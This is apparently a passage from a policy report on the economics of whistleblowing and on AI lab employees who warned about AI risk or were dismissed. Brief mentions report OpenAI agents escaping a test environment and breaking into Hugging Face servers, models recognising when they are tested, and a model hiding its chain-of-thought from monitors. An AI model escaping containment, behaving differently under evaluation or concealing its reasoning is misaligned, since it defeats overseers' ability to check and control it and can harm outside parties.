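Expectations about retaliation depend partly on what happened to earlier whistleblowers. The best large source of evidence is lawsuits under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets private individuals sue companies on the government's behalf for defrauding it and receive 15% to 30% of any money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*) collected 5,138 of these lawsuits, filed between 1994 and 2012, and traced up to 1,168 of the employees who brought them.

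More than half of the employees had first raised the problem inside the company. By their own account, the company ignored the issue in 60% of cases, tried to cover it up in 10% and opened an internal investigation in 6%. It fired 37% of them, and another 7% resigned. About a fifth reported no retaliation.

These figures come from people who were suing their employers and had reason to describe them harshly. The sample also leaves out employees whose company fixed the problem, because they had no need to sue. Retaliation is probably less common among all employees who raise a concern than among those who sue.

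Dey and colleagues found career profiles for 89 whistleblowers from publicly traded companies. These whistleblowers were out of work for 1.1 years on average. Their next job was as good as or better than the old one in 52% of cases and worse in 10%, while 21% became self-employed. About 35% changed industry. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a public profile, so the full group of whistleblowers may have done worse than these 89.

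The often-quoted income loss of 7.3% to 8.6% comes from an even smaller group. Dey and colleagues matched 86 of these whistleblowers with 86 coworkers of similar age and position at the same companies, and compared them one, five and ten years after the lawsuit. They used the median income of each person's neighbourhood because they didn't observe actual pay. The whistleblowers' neighbourhoods had median incomes $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower than their coworkers'. Someone who lost half her salary but kept her house would show no loss on this measure, so the true fall in earnings could be considerably larger.

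The background checks found little sign of lasting damage outside work. Whistleblowers were no more likely than their colleagues to divorce, go bankrupt or get into trouble with the law. They were more likely to face court judgments or claims on their property for unpaid debts, mainly in the first year. The checks relied on public records, which wouldn't show depression or anxiety.

Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers who sued could expect an average reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than twenty years of the measured income loss. That figure is an 18.5% chance of a settlement multiplied by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a whistleblower's share of about 20%. Roughly four in five would receive nothing, and those who did get a reward waited four years on average. Someone deciding whether to risk their mortgage on the chance of a reward would be right to value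 that chance at much less than $140,000.

The prospect of money seems to bring more people forward. Three appeals court rulings, in 1994, 2002 and 2007, made whistleblower lawsuits more lucrative in some parts of the country. Courts there received 6.9% more of these lawsuits than they otherwise would have. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case, and a larger share ended in settlement, so the additional cases don't seem to have been frivolous. The higher rewards didn't reduce the share of employees who raised the problem internally first.

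### What carries over to AI companies

These studies give fairly good evidence that some workers report more when they have less to lose from retaliation. The sizes of the effects are much less useful for predicting what AI researchers will do. Dahl and Knepper's formula for the loss from dismissal helps explain why.

Suppose a hotel worker earns $30,000 a year and would have a 60% chance of finding another job at $28,000, while an AI researcher earns $500,000 and would have a 95% chance of finding another job at the same pay. The table shows what each would lose over a year if fired, before and after a cut in benefits like North Carolina's. All the figures except the benefits are invented.

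| Worker | Loss with a $14,000 benefit | Loss with a $7,000 benefit | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hotel worker | $7,600 | $10,400 | 37% |
| AI researcher, salary only | $24,300 | $24,650 | 1% |
| AI researcher with $2 million of unvested stock | $2,024,300 | $2,024,650 | 0.02% |

The cut makes a large difference to the hotel worker and almost none to the researcher, because losing the job itself would hurt her relatively little. We therefore can't use the 36.9% estimate to predict how many more AI researchers would speak out if their jobs were safe. For the researcher, a promise that she could keep her stock after a dismissal would be closer to an increase in unemployment benefits, but none of these studies tested anything like that.

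High pay doesn't necessarily make people less sensitive to retaliation. When Dahl and Knepper split their harassment data by industry pay, unemployment had about the same effect in the better-paid half as in the worse-paid half. But neither estimate was statistically significant, and the better-paid half covered industries with above-average wages rather than people with millions of dollars in stock. Only six of the False Claims Act whistleblowers with career profiles had been senior managers. None of the six moved to a job as good as the old one, but six people are too few to support a conclusion about well-paid staff.

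The whistleblowers with career profiles were out of work for a year on average. An AI researcher whom several companies want to hire probably wouldn't be out of work that long. Having to change industry might be a bigger problem. A hospital accountant who reports false billing can do similar work for a manufacturer, but a safety researcher whom the frontier developers refused to hire would lose access to the work she cares about.

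A bigger difference is that the workers in these studies were mostly reporting conduct that an agency or court could punish. Safety inspectors can fine an employer, the EEOC can find that a charge has merit, and a False Claims Act lawsuit can recover stolen money. An AI researcher may be worried about a model whose release breaks no law. California's SB 53 protects some reports of catastrophic danger, as described earlier, but that protection doesn't give the official who receives a report the power to stop a release.

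How much it would help to loosen researchers' financial ties to their employer depends on how likely they think a regulator is to act. Suppose a researcher would give up $5 million to have a danger fixed, and the expected cost of retaliation is $600,000. If she thinks there is a 2% chance that a regulator will act, reporting is worth $100,000 to her, so she stays silent, and she would still stay silent if the cost were halved to $300,000. If she thinks the chance is 20%, reporting is worth $1 million, and she speaks out in either case. The lower cost changes her decision only if she puts the chance between 6% and 12%. Where regulators have little power, many researchers could put the chance below 6%, and protecting their stock would then do little on its own.

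Motives differ too. Many of the workers in the benefit and harassment studies were trying to stop something that was hurting them, while a safety researcher usually witnesses a risk that she shares with everyone else. With less personally at stake, she could be easier to deter. But many people choose safety work because they care about the risk, so they may be harder to deter than an average employee who happens to notice a problem.

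The findings on stock options are the hardest to apply to AI researchers. If options worth a few thousand dollars per person really kept staff quiet about false accounts, stock worth millions should have a powerful effect. But if the pattern came from company size or inflated share prices, it isn't evidence about AI researchers. Disclosures may also affect the share price differently. The price almost always falls when investors learn that a company has invented its profits. When an employee reveals that a model is dangerously capable, investors also learn that it is capable, so employees may not expect to lose much money. Stock would probably do more to discourage a report that the company had hidden a failed safety test from a regulator, which is closer to financial misreporting.

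The research on secrecy agreements may carry over to AI companies better than the rest. OpenAI's former exit terms restricted speech directly, and people who have left a company have no job there to lose. Relaxing such terms could bring out more criticism even from researchers who are rich and have good offers elsewhere. But if confidentiality duties remained, much of the additional criticism might be general warnings.

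## Experiments on stock pay, rewards and willingness to report

To study stock options and whistleblowing, Call and colleagues had to compare companies that also differed in other ways. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the pay at random. If one group imagines holding stock they can sell and a similar group imagines holding stock they can't, a clear difference in their answers probably comes from whether they can sell the stock.

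In most of these experiments, participants read about an invented employee who discovers a fraud, then rate how likely they would be to report it. Researchers vary details of the case between groups, such as the employee's pay. In other experiments, participants, usually students, play games for real money in which one player can break a rule at other people's expense and another can expose the rule-breaker. Players in these games make real choices but can lose only a few dollars. Participants who read an invented case can't lose any money, even if the employee in it could lose a fortune.

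### Stock that managers can't sell yet

Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers’ Decisions*, compared restricted stock, which the holder can't sell yet, with unrestricted stock. Restricted stock made managers more likely to report a fraud when a large reward was available, contrary to the simple view that locked-up stock silences people. Without a large reward, it could weaken whistleblowing.

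The proposed explanation is that managers with unrestricted stock have a reason to keep quiet and sell quickly, before anyone reports the fraud and the price falls.

To illustrate the reward's effect with invented figures, suppose a manager holds $1 million of stock that will lose 30% of its value if the fraud comes out. If she can't sell, reporting would cost her $300,000, so she may stay silent, but a $500,000 reward would more than cover that loss. If she can sell, she can keep the full $1 million by selling first. That sale would be illegal, and reporting the fraud afterwards could lead investigators to it, so she may stay silent despite the reward.

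The explanation depends on when people can sell their shares, so it fits an AI researcher's vested shares better than her unvested ones, which she risks losing. By this reasoning, Anthropic's preset trading plans, which make it hard to sell quickly, would encourage reporting only if staff could also expect a large reward.

### Vesting dates and exercise prices

For *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people who had received stock options, most of them managers or executives. They read about a department manager who discovers that a more senior manager is repeatedly recording expenses as assets, which inflates the company's earnings. Options make up about 80% of the department manager's yearly pay. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline website.

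Scheetz and colleagues varied two details. The first quarter of the options vested either the next day or in four years. The company's shares traded at $30, and the options let the manager buy them for either $20, which would give an immediate profit, or $40, which would make the options worthless for now. The table shows the average answers.

| When the first options vest | Option to buy at $20 | Option to buy at $40 |
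|---|---:|---:|
| The next day | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

People were most willing to report when they had valuable options that were about to vest. Scheetz and colleagues explain this with a psychological theory that people think concretely about things that are close and abstractly about things that are distant. In their account, someone whose valuable options will vest soon sees clearly what the fraud could cost the company and acts to stop it, while someone whose options are worthless and far from vesting is free to think about what is right. People with valuable options that vest later, or worthless options that vest soon, see neither consideration as clearly.

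The evidence for this pattern is weak. Scheetz and colleagues report a 3.4% probability of a pattern this strong appearing by chance, but they used a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about 7%, just above the conventional 5% threshold. Adjusting for participants' experience and self-interest brings it just below 5%. The two details and their combination explain only 1.7% of the variation in people's answers. All four averages are also high, so most participants said they would probably report whatever their options were worth.

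Participants were also not asked when they would report. A participant whose options vested the next day could plan to collect them first and then use the hotline. That would count as a strong intention to report, even though the options had delayed the report.

Of the participants whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock on discovering the fraud, and 85% recognised that this was insider trading. (The paper's introduction gives the share who would sell as half.) Those who planned to sell were no more likely to say they would report, which is evidence against explaining the high score in the first cell of the table by the fact that people who can cash out first have less to lose by reporting. People with worthless options were also about as likely to say they would sell as people with valuable ones. They may have been thinking of other shares, or may not have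 fully understood the terms. At least a fifth of participants at first gave the wrong answer when asked whether stock was a large part of the manager's pay.

Scheetz and colleagues also surveyed 216 people about the case without stock options. This group's average was 5.85, against 5.69 for everyone in the options experiment, a difference that is not statistically significant. The researchers take this as support for Sloan's doubts about whether options silence staff. But they recruited this group separately rather than assigning people at random, and it contained more men and more people with little work experience. More than half of the group had also held stock options at some time.

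*Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), by the same three researchers, found that people at public companies tended to be more willing to report when their stock had longer left to vest, while those at private companies tended to be more willing when it had less time left. If the result carried over to AI companies, long vesting schedules would encourage reporting at Anthropic, which is now public, and discourage it at OpenAI, which is still private. Because the effect reversed between the two kinds of company, it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a stock plan around it.

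### Payments and public approval

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a game with 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some students joined firms of one manager and two employees, and six others in each session played members of the public. To build some loyalty, the firms first did puzzles and arithmetic together, and each member earned money from the group's correct answers.

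The manager could then double the firm's shared fund by solving hard multiplication problems or by "breaking the law", which took $1 from each member of the public. Employees received part of the fund, so they benefited from the crime. Before learning what the manager had done, each employee decided whether to report any lawbreaking. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public didn't get its money back.

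Butler and colleagues varied three things. Some employees could receive a $5 reward, which turned the $2.50 cost into a $2.50 gain. Some knew that members of the public could send whistleblowers a smiling, neutral or frowning face. In some sessions but not others, the public knew that lawbreaking cost them money. The table shows the share of employees who chose to report.

| Conditions | Public unaware of its losses | Public aware of its losses |
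|---|---:|---:|
| No reward, no messages | 19% | 23% |
| Reward, no messages | 59% | 21% |
| No reward, messages | 9% | 18% |
| Reward and messages | 40% | 57% |

The reward greatly increased reporting in three of the four comparisons. It made no difference in the fourth, where the public knew about its losses but couldn't send messages. Butler and colleagues hadn't predicted this. They suggest payment might have displaced a moral motive that was stronger when the victims knew they had been harmed.

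Letting the public judge employees by sending them messages had mixed effects. It raised reporting from 21% to 57% when the public knew about its losses and a reward was available. When the public didn't know, it seemed to lower reporting, perhaps because employees expected people to see them as disloyal. That fear was mostly misplaced, since only 4% of the public's responses to whistleblowers were frowning faces, while 63% were smiling ones. Each condition had 20 to 34 employees, so the exact percentages are unreliable. One figure of 9%, for instance, represents two people out of 22.

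A safety researcher's position may be closer to that of the employees whose public didn't know about its losses, because the danger she wants to report may not have hurt anyone yet. If so, anonymity might make her more willing to speak. But the game left out judgement by colleagues, which could matter more to her. Its closest evidence on loyalty is that employees were less willing to report when their teammates had performed well relative to them in the earlier tasks. A researcher who admires her colleagues and has shared in their success may be similarly reluctant.

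The stakes in the game were smaller than the stated dollar amounts. Butler and colleagues paid students for only one of the session's four stages, chosen at random, and then applied only one of the two employees' decisions. Reporting without a reward therefore had an expected cost of about 30 cents, even if the manager was certain to break the law. Two-thirds of employees still didn't report, though reporting would have cost many of them money. A person who won't give up 30 cents to punish a stranger might still give up a great deal to prevent a catastrophe, so the game is a better guide to which conditions affect reporting than to how many people would report.

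### When rewards don't help

Other experiments also show that money can increase reporting, though cheaper measures may help too. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, found that rewards, fines for staying silent and a simple command to report each made people in a laboratory game more likely to report. A company could give its staff such a command at almost no cost, though employees might not believe that managers meant it.

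A reward can also discourage reporting if people know about it but don't qualify. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) describes an experiment in which Leslie Berger, Stephen Perreault and James Wainberg gave invented cases to 166 graduate accounting students. The students thought reporting was more likely when the whistleblower would receive a reward, but less likely when the fraud was too small to qualify for one. Real programmes have such limits. According to Florida Atlantic University, the SEC pays only if a report leads to a recovery of at least $1 million, and the American tax authority's threshold can be as high as $2 million.

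A dangerous AI model may break no financial rule, so even a correct report might recover no money. If AI researchers came to think of whistleblowing as something the government pays for, an unpaid report could seem less worthwhile than if nobody had mentioned money. Carrier Management (2015) describes an experiment that supports this worry. Raising the payment made people more willing to report a fraud only if the experimenters had already offered them money. Taylor, one of the experimenters, thought the first offer led people to treat reporting as an economic decision.

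Rewards may also do little to encourage reporting among people who expect retaliation. In an experiment on internal reporting, *Whistleblowing on Fraud for Pay* found that when the threat of retaliation was low, offering money increased people's trust in the organisation, which made them more willing to report. When the threat was high, money had no significant effect on trust, and among those offered it, people motivated by the work itself trusted the organisation less than people motivated by external rewards did. Many safety researchers are probably motivated by the work itself, so bonuses for raising concerns might achieve little unless the company first made it safe to raise them.

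Very large rewards could reduce what employees know. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a theoretical model in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who can fix it or report it to a regulator. If the reward for reporting is too large, the manager keeps the defect secret and the worker can't fix it. An AI company would find it harder to hide defects from its safety testers, because they produce many of the worrying results themselves. But it could limit which models they test or divide the results among several teams.

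### From stated intentions to real reports

People often misjudge what they would do in a situation they have never faced. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, surveyed 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia and compared hypothetical decisions about reporting fraud and corruption with real ones. The same factors influenced both, but people imagining the decision underestimated how much retaliation and the company's compliance measures would affect them. Experiments with hypothetical cases can therefore help identify what influences reporting but give a poor estimate of how strong the influence is.

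If AI researchers make the same mistake, experiments with invented cases will understate how much fear of retaliation keeps them from reporting. The options experiment may understate this effect further because its participants could report through an anonymous hotline, which would offer less protection in a small safety team.

The experiments also make the wrongdoing unusually clear. Participants know that the manager is falsifying the accounts or taking money from the public, and they only have to decide whether to report it. A safety researcher may first have to decide whether a test result shows a serious danger, while capable colleagues argue that it doesn't. If she has $5 million of unvested shares, she may find the reassuring interpretation more convincing without noticing the stock's influence, and conclude that there is nothing to report. An experiment could test this by giving AI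 engineers the same ambiguous safety results, randomly varying the stock they imagine holding, and asking first whether the model is safe to release and then whether they would report a concern.

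## Cases of AI company staff who spoke out

Participants in those experiments could lose a few dollars at most, while AI company staff who spoke out risked their jobs and stock. Most of those who gave their names had already resigned or were about to. Most also warned about AI in general rather than revealing a particular failure at their company.

### Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have limited his freedom to criticise the company. According to AIWI, his refusal put about $2 million of vested equity at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI.

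Kokotajlo couldn't know whether OpenAI would carry out its threat. By the decision rule described earlier, someone who thought they had a 50% chance of losing $2 million would refuse only if the freedom to criticise was worth more than $1 million to them. The following month OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity, so Kokotajlo seems to have kept his, but he still had a duty of confidentiality to the company.

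In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve others published the Right to Warn letter, seven of them by name and six anonymously. Besides Kokotajlo, the named signatories were the former OpenAI employees William Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Ziegler and Carroll Wainwright, the former DeepMind engineer Ramana Kumar, and Neel Nanda, whom AIWI lists under Google DeepMind, where he still worked. The signatories objected to broad confidentiality agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that they also objected to whistleblower laws that cover only illegal conduct, because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked for the right to disclose dangers but didn't disclose any specific danger.

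Fortune reports that another group, which included former OpenAI staff, later wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to warn that the company's planned restructuring would remove the officials' power to protect its charitable mission. The plan was already public, so this letter didn't expose a secret either.

### Two resignations and a dismissal in early 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety, and that the dismissal came within weeks of her objections. OpenAI attributed the dismissal to "sexual discrimination against a male employee" and said it was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She denies the accusation.

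Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, argue that almost nobody could prove that this was retaliation. They are right that it would be hard to prove, because an employee who objects to a product may also have treated a colleague badly, and an employer that wants to remove a critic can act on a complaint it would otherwise have ignored. An outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated other managers who faced similar accusations. If this was retaliation, OpenAI retaliated over an objection raised inside the company.

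Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February. In a public letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and that he planned to study poetry. He also described how hard it was to let values govern actions at the company, where employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*.

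Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned the same week, on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained her decision in a guest essay in The New York Times. Her readers could judge the advertisements for themselves, but not the pressures Sharma described.

Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had probably vested a lot of stock. Protecting its value was a reason to keep his warning vague, though nothing suggests that this influenced him.

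### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon reached a far larger audience than any of them. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from enormous amounts of text. He moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*.

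In July, a swarm of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation that alarmed Coxon. He told his managers at Anthropic about his concerns and considered moving into a safety role, but decided that even safety work there "felt like being complicit in the race." Before leaving, he met Kokotajlo, who told him quitting was the right decision.

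Coxon announced his resignation on X in early September. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger and raced anyway. He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

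He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the common criticism that insiders who give such warnings exaggerate the power of AI to make their shares more valuable.

However, Coxon still owned OpenAI stock, which would probably lose value if his warning led governments to slow down the whole industry. This gave him a reason to keep quiet. The stock may also have made resigning easier, because after about three years at OpenAI he could afford to lose a first instalment of Anthropic shares more easily than someone in their first job could.

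Axios' headline called him a whistleblower, but he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He expected the pressure to race to make companies "cut corners" in future. He also told Mills that AI models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them, which is a problem for safety tests but not misconduct by Anthropic. He was a well-informed researcher giving a public warning, but he had not worked on safety.

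The post drew attention out of proportion to any new information in it. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 100 million people viewed it within days, compared with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post that Jan Leike wrote on leaving OpenAI in 2024. Sharma's letter had about a million views in its first two days. Someone deciding whether to resign in protest can therefore hardly predict how much attention the warning will get, and its timing may matter as much as its content.

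The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. On 5 October he testified to New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who was promoting a package of AI bills. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, also testified. According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control to AI on its current path.

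### Colleagues who agreed, and researchers who left DeepMind

Two team leaders who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, Nolan reports. Hubinger added that the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried.

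There have been no reports of Anthropic punishing Hubinger or Marks, though a smaller stock grant or a missed promotion would be hard to see from outside. Dismissing them would have been awkward, because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown within a week of Coxon's post, and the two men had said something close to the company's own position in blunter terms. Their example shows that Anthropic tolerated warnings about AI in general, but it would tell an employee little about how the company would respond to an accusation that it had hidden a failed test.

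Two safety researchers who had left DeepMind gave similar warnings that month. Josh Engels had moved to METR three weeks before he posted and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). Bilal Chughtai wrote that AI could kill everyone and called for more transparency and a slower pace.

Turner's complaint was more specific. He had left DeepMind earlier in the year after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that, he said, lacked safeguards against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Kanchwala, in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, reports that he spent months urging stronger restrictions before resigning, and that around 600 Google employees had opposed the agreement. Turner's internal efforts failed, and he criticized the deal publicly only after he had left.

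### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had criticised the direction of AI development while working there. Mikita Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans, and Jasmine Wang had written about the danger of speeding up AI that improves itself. Tomek Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. The blogger thezvi collected these posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

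The dispute grew out of work on chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. Safety researchers read this reasoning for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Balesni wanted companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI then began looking for the source of the leak.

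*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI's security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom the company suspected of passing on secrets. A week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

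In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking. They say that talking to outsiders was part of Korbak's job because he was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. They say Balesni removed sensitive details from his proposal before sharing it and kept his managers informed. Wang, by their account, had access to an executive's email for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive message by accident.

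OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations and did not fire the safety team members for raising safety concerns (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It has not made the details public. Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because they could have supported either side. It is reasonable for an AI company to protect its model designs and for a researcher who works with outside auditors to talk to them often.

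All three had joined or rejoined OpenAI in 2025 or later. If their first stock grants vested over four years, most of that stock would still have been unvested when the company dismissed them.

The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI had a sound reason for them. The hypothetical researcher has $2 million of unvested stock and values speaking out at $500,000. If she sees a 10% chance of dismissal, her expected loss is $200,000 and she speaks out. If the news raises her estimate to 30%, her expected loss is $600,000 and she keeps quiet. If, as the three say, none of them received a written explanation, she also can't tell which conduct to avoid. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is an interested party, and nobody has measured how widespread that fear is.

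Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that after the dismissals, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. At the New York hearing, OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, said the company had strong policies against retaliation but that she hadn't been involved in the decision.

OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, who had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. So at least four of the five people in these two episodes worked on safety when they lost their jobs. The cases suggest a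 pattern but may not be representative, because journalists have less reason to write about leakers in other departments, and OpenAI hasn't said how many other people it has dismissed for similar reasons.

### Anonymous disclosures and leak tracing

People who disclose specific internal facts usually do so anonymously. AIWI reviewed more than 70 whistleblowing cases and published 22, of which 16 were anonymous and six involved named people. It relied on public sources, invited the people in the case studies to comment and did not contact the companies.

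Only the first of the six named cases, which covers Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn signatories, concerns preparations for AGI. The others come from the wider technology industry:

- Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents about harm caused by Facebook's products.
- Jack Poulson resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China.
- Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google after executives blocked her research on AI risks.
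- Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla.
- Shane Jones told the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures.

AIWI found that people in all six cases tried internal channels before going outside. Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking for clarification at Google before he resigned. It is plausible that people raise concerns internally first, since more than half of the False Claims Act whistleblowers described earlier also did so. But six cases chosen from more than 70 can't show how common this is, and, like the lawsuits, they leave out everyone whose manager fixed the problem.

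AIWI also reports that every named case led to some change at the company. People rarely write case studies of disclosures that achieved nothing, so these cases probably overstate the usual effect of speaking out. The personal outcomes varied more. Three of the six founded organisations, and one still works for the same employer. Krupski won two court cases and about £10,000 but remains unemployed.

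The 16 anonymous cases appeared in the press between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists seven about OpenAI, six about xAI, two about Meta and one about Anthropic. They include some of the most specific information about safety work at any frontier developer. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days, and that it had tested earlier versions of models than it released. A regulator could check claims like these against the company's records.

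AIWI's sample doesn't support its conclusion that anonymous disclosure is far outpacing named disclosure. Three of the 16 cases relied largely on government officials or federal employees, and others concern business matters such as delays in building data centres. AIWI also chose the named and anonymous cases separately, over different periods. In September 2026 alone, Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Engels and Chughtai gave warnings under their own names. The cases do support the narrower conclusion that people tend to hide their names when they reveal internal facts and use them when they talk about AI in general.

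One of the 16 cases helps explain why. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal Slack messages, emails and documents. When the team gave it a news article, it searched for matching text and for the employees who could have seen that text. The report relies on one anonymous source, so it is weaker evidence than the account of shortened testing.

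Suppose an article draws on three documents that 400, 60 and 25 employees can open, and only four people have access to all three. Such a tool could cut the list of suspects from 400 to four within minutes, though three of the four may be innocent. The more detail a source gives a journalist, the shorter this list becomes. A statement that the company is moving too fast matches no particular document, so a search would find nothing. Leak tracing therefore deters the detailed disclosures that would be most useful to a regulator, while general warnings remain almost as safe as before.

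### How the cases compare with the predictions

The table lists the main cases. "Stock at risk" means stock the person could have lost by speaking out or, if they resigned, by leaving.

| Case | Employment status | Stock at risk | Type of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Left OpenAI | About $2 million, vested | Public warning, after refusing to sign |
| Right to Warn letter, 2024 | Current and former staff, six of them anonymous | Varied | Public request for safer ways to warn |
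| Beiermeister, January 2026 | Employed, then dismissed by OpenAI | Amount not reported | Internal objection to a product |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Resigned from Anthropic | Amount not reported | Public warning |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Resigned from OpenAI | Amount not reported | Public essay |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Resigned from Anthropic | All his Anthropic stock, none of it vested | Internal concerns, then public warning |
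| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | Employed at Anthropic | Any unvested stock | Public warning |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, 2026 | Employed, then dismissed by OpenAI | Probably most of their first grants | Internal concerns and public warnings |
| AIWI's anonymous cases, 2025–26 | Current and former staff, and some outsiders | Unknown | Mostly leaks to journalists |

If ties to an employer keep staff quiet, staff should be most cautious when speaking out is riskiest. The cases fit this fairly well, since current employees signed general warnings while internal details came from anonymous sources. But confidentiality agreements would produce the same pattern. They restrict former employees as well as current ones, and someone with no stock could still be sued for publishing a test result.

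Hirschman's theory predicts that people complain more internally when leaving is hard. Coxon, Turner and the three OpenAI researchers all argued their case internally. Coxon could leave easily and left after four months, while Turner kept trying for longer. This fits the theory if Turner had more to lose, but their holdings aren't public, and two people could differ in patience for many other reasons.

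Coxon is a clear exception to the prediction that people wait for a vesting date. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked there for years and presumably held vested stock. Their vesting dates are private, so outsiders cannot check whether they waited. The release of Anthropic shares from the lock-up in 2027 will make it easier to look for a cluster of resignations and warnings, because the release dates are public and apply to thousands of people at once.

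Engels's case is some evidence for the selection problem described earlier. He turned down Anthropic and OpenAI because he thought the danger was serious, so he never held stock in either. A study comparing the two companies' employees by the size of their holdings would leave him out.

### What the cases leave out

A list of people who spoke out does not show how many others had something to say and kept quiet, so it can make a strong deterrent look harmless. Suppose 1,000 researchers have a serious concern, and 800 of them hold a lot of unvested stock. If 1% of those 800 and 3% of the other 200 speak out, the public will hear from eight people with large holdings and six with small ones. Most known cases would then involve people who put large holdings at risk, even though those holdings had cut the chance of speaking out by two-thirds.

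Kokotajlo's refusal shows how one visible case can distract from many invisible ones. AIWI cites a LessWrong post's rough figure of more than 500 former OpenAI employees who had signed the lifelong ban on criticism. Many of them may have had no complaint, but while the ban was secret, outsiders had no reason to notice their silence.

More people seem to worry privately than speak publicly. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) draws on months of conversations with dozens of people inside the companies, who sounded increasingly frightened. Journalists are more likely to hear from frightened employees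 than from contented ones, so its reporting can't show what share of the staff feel that way.

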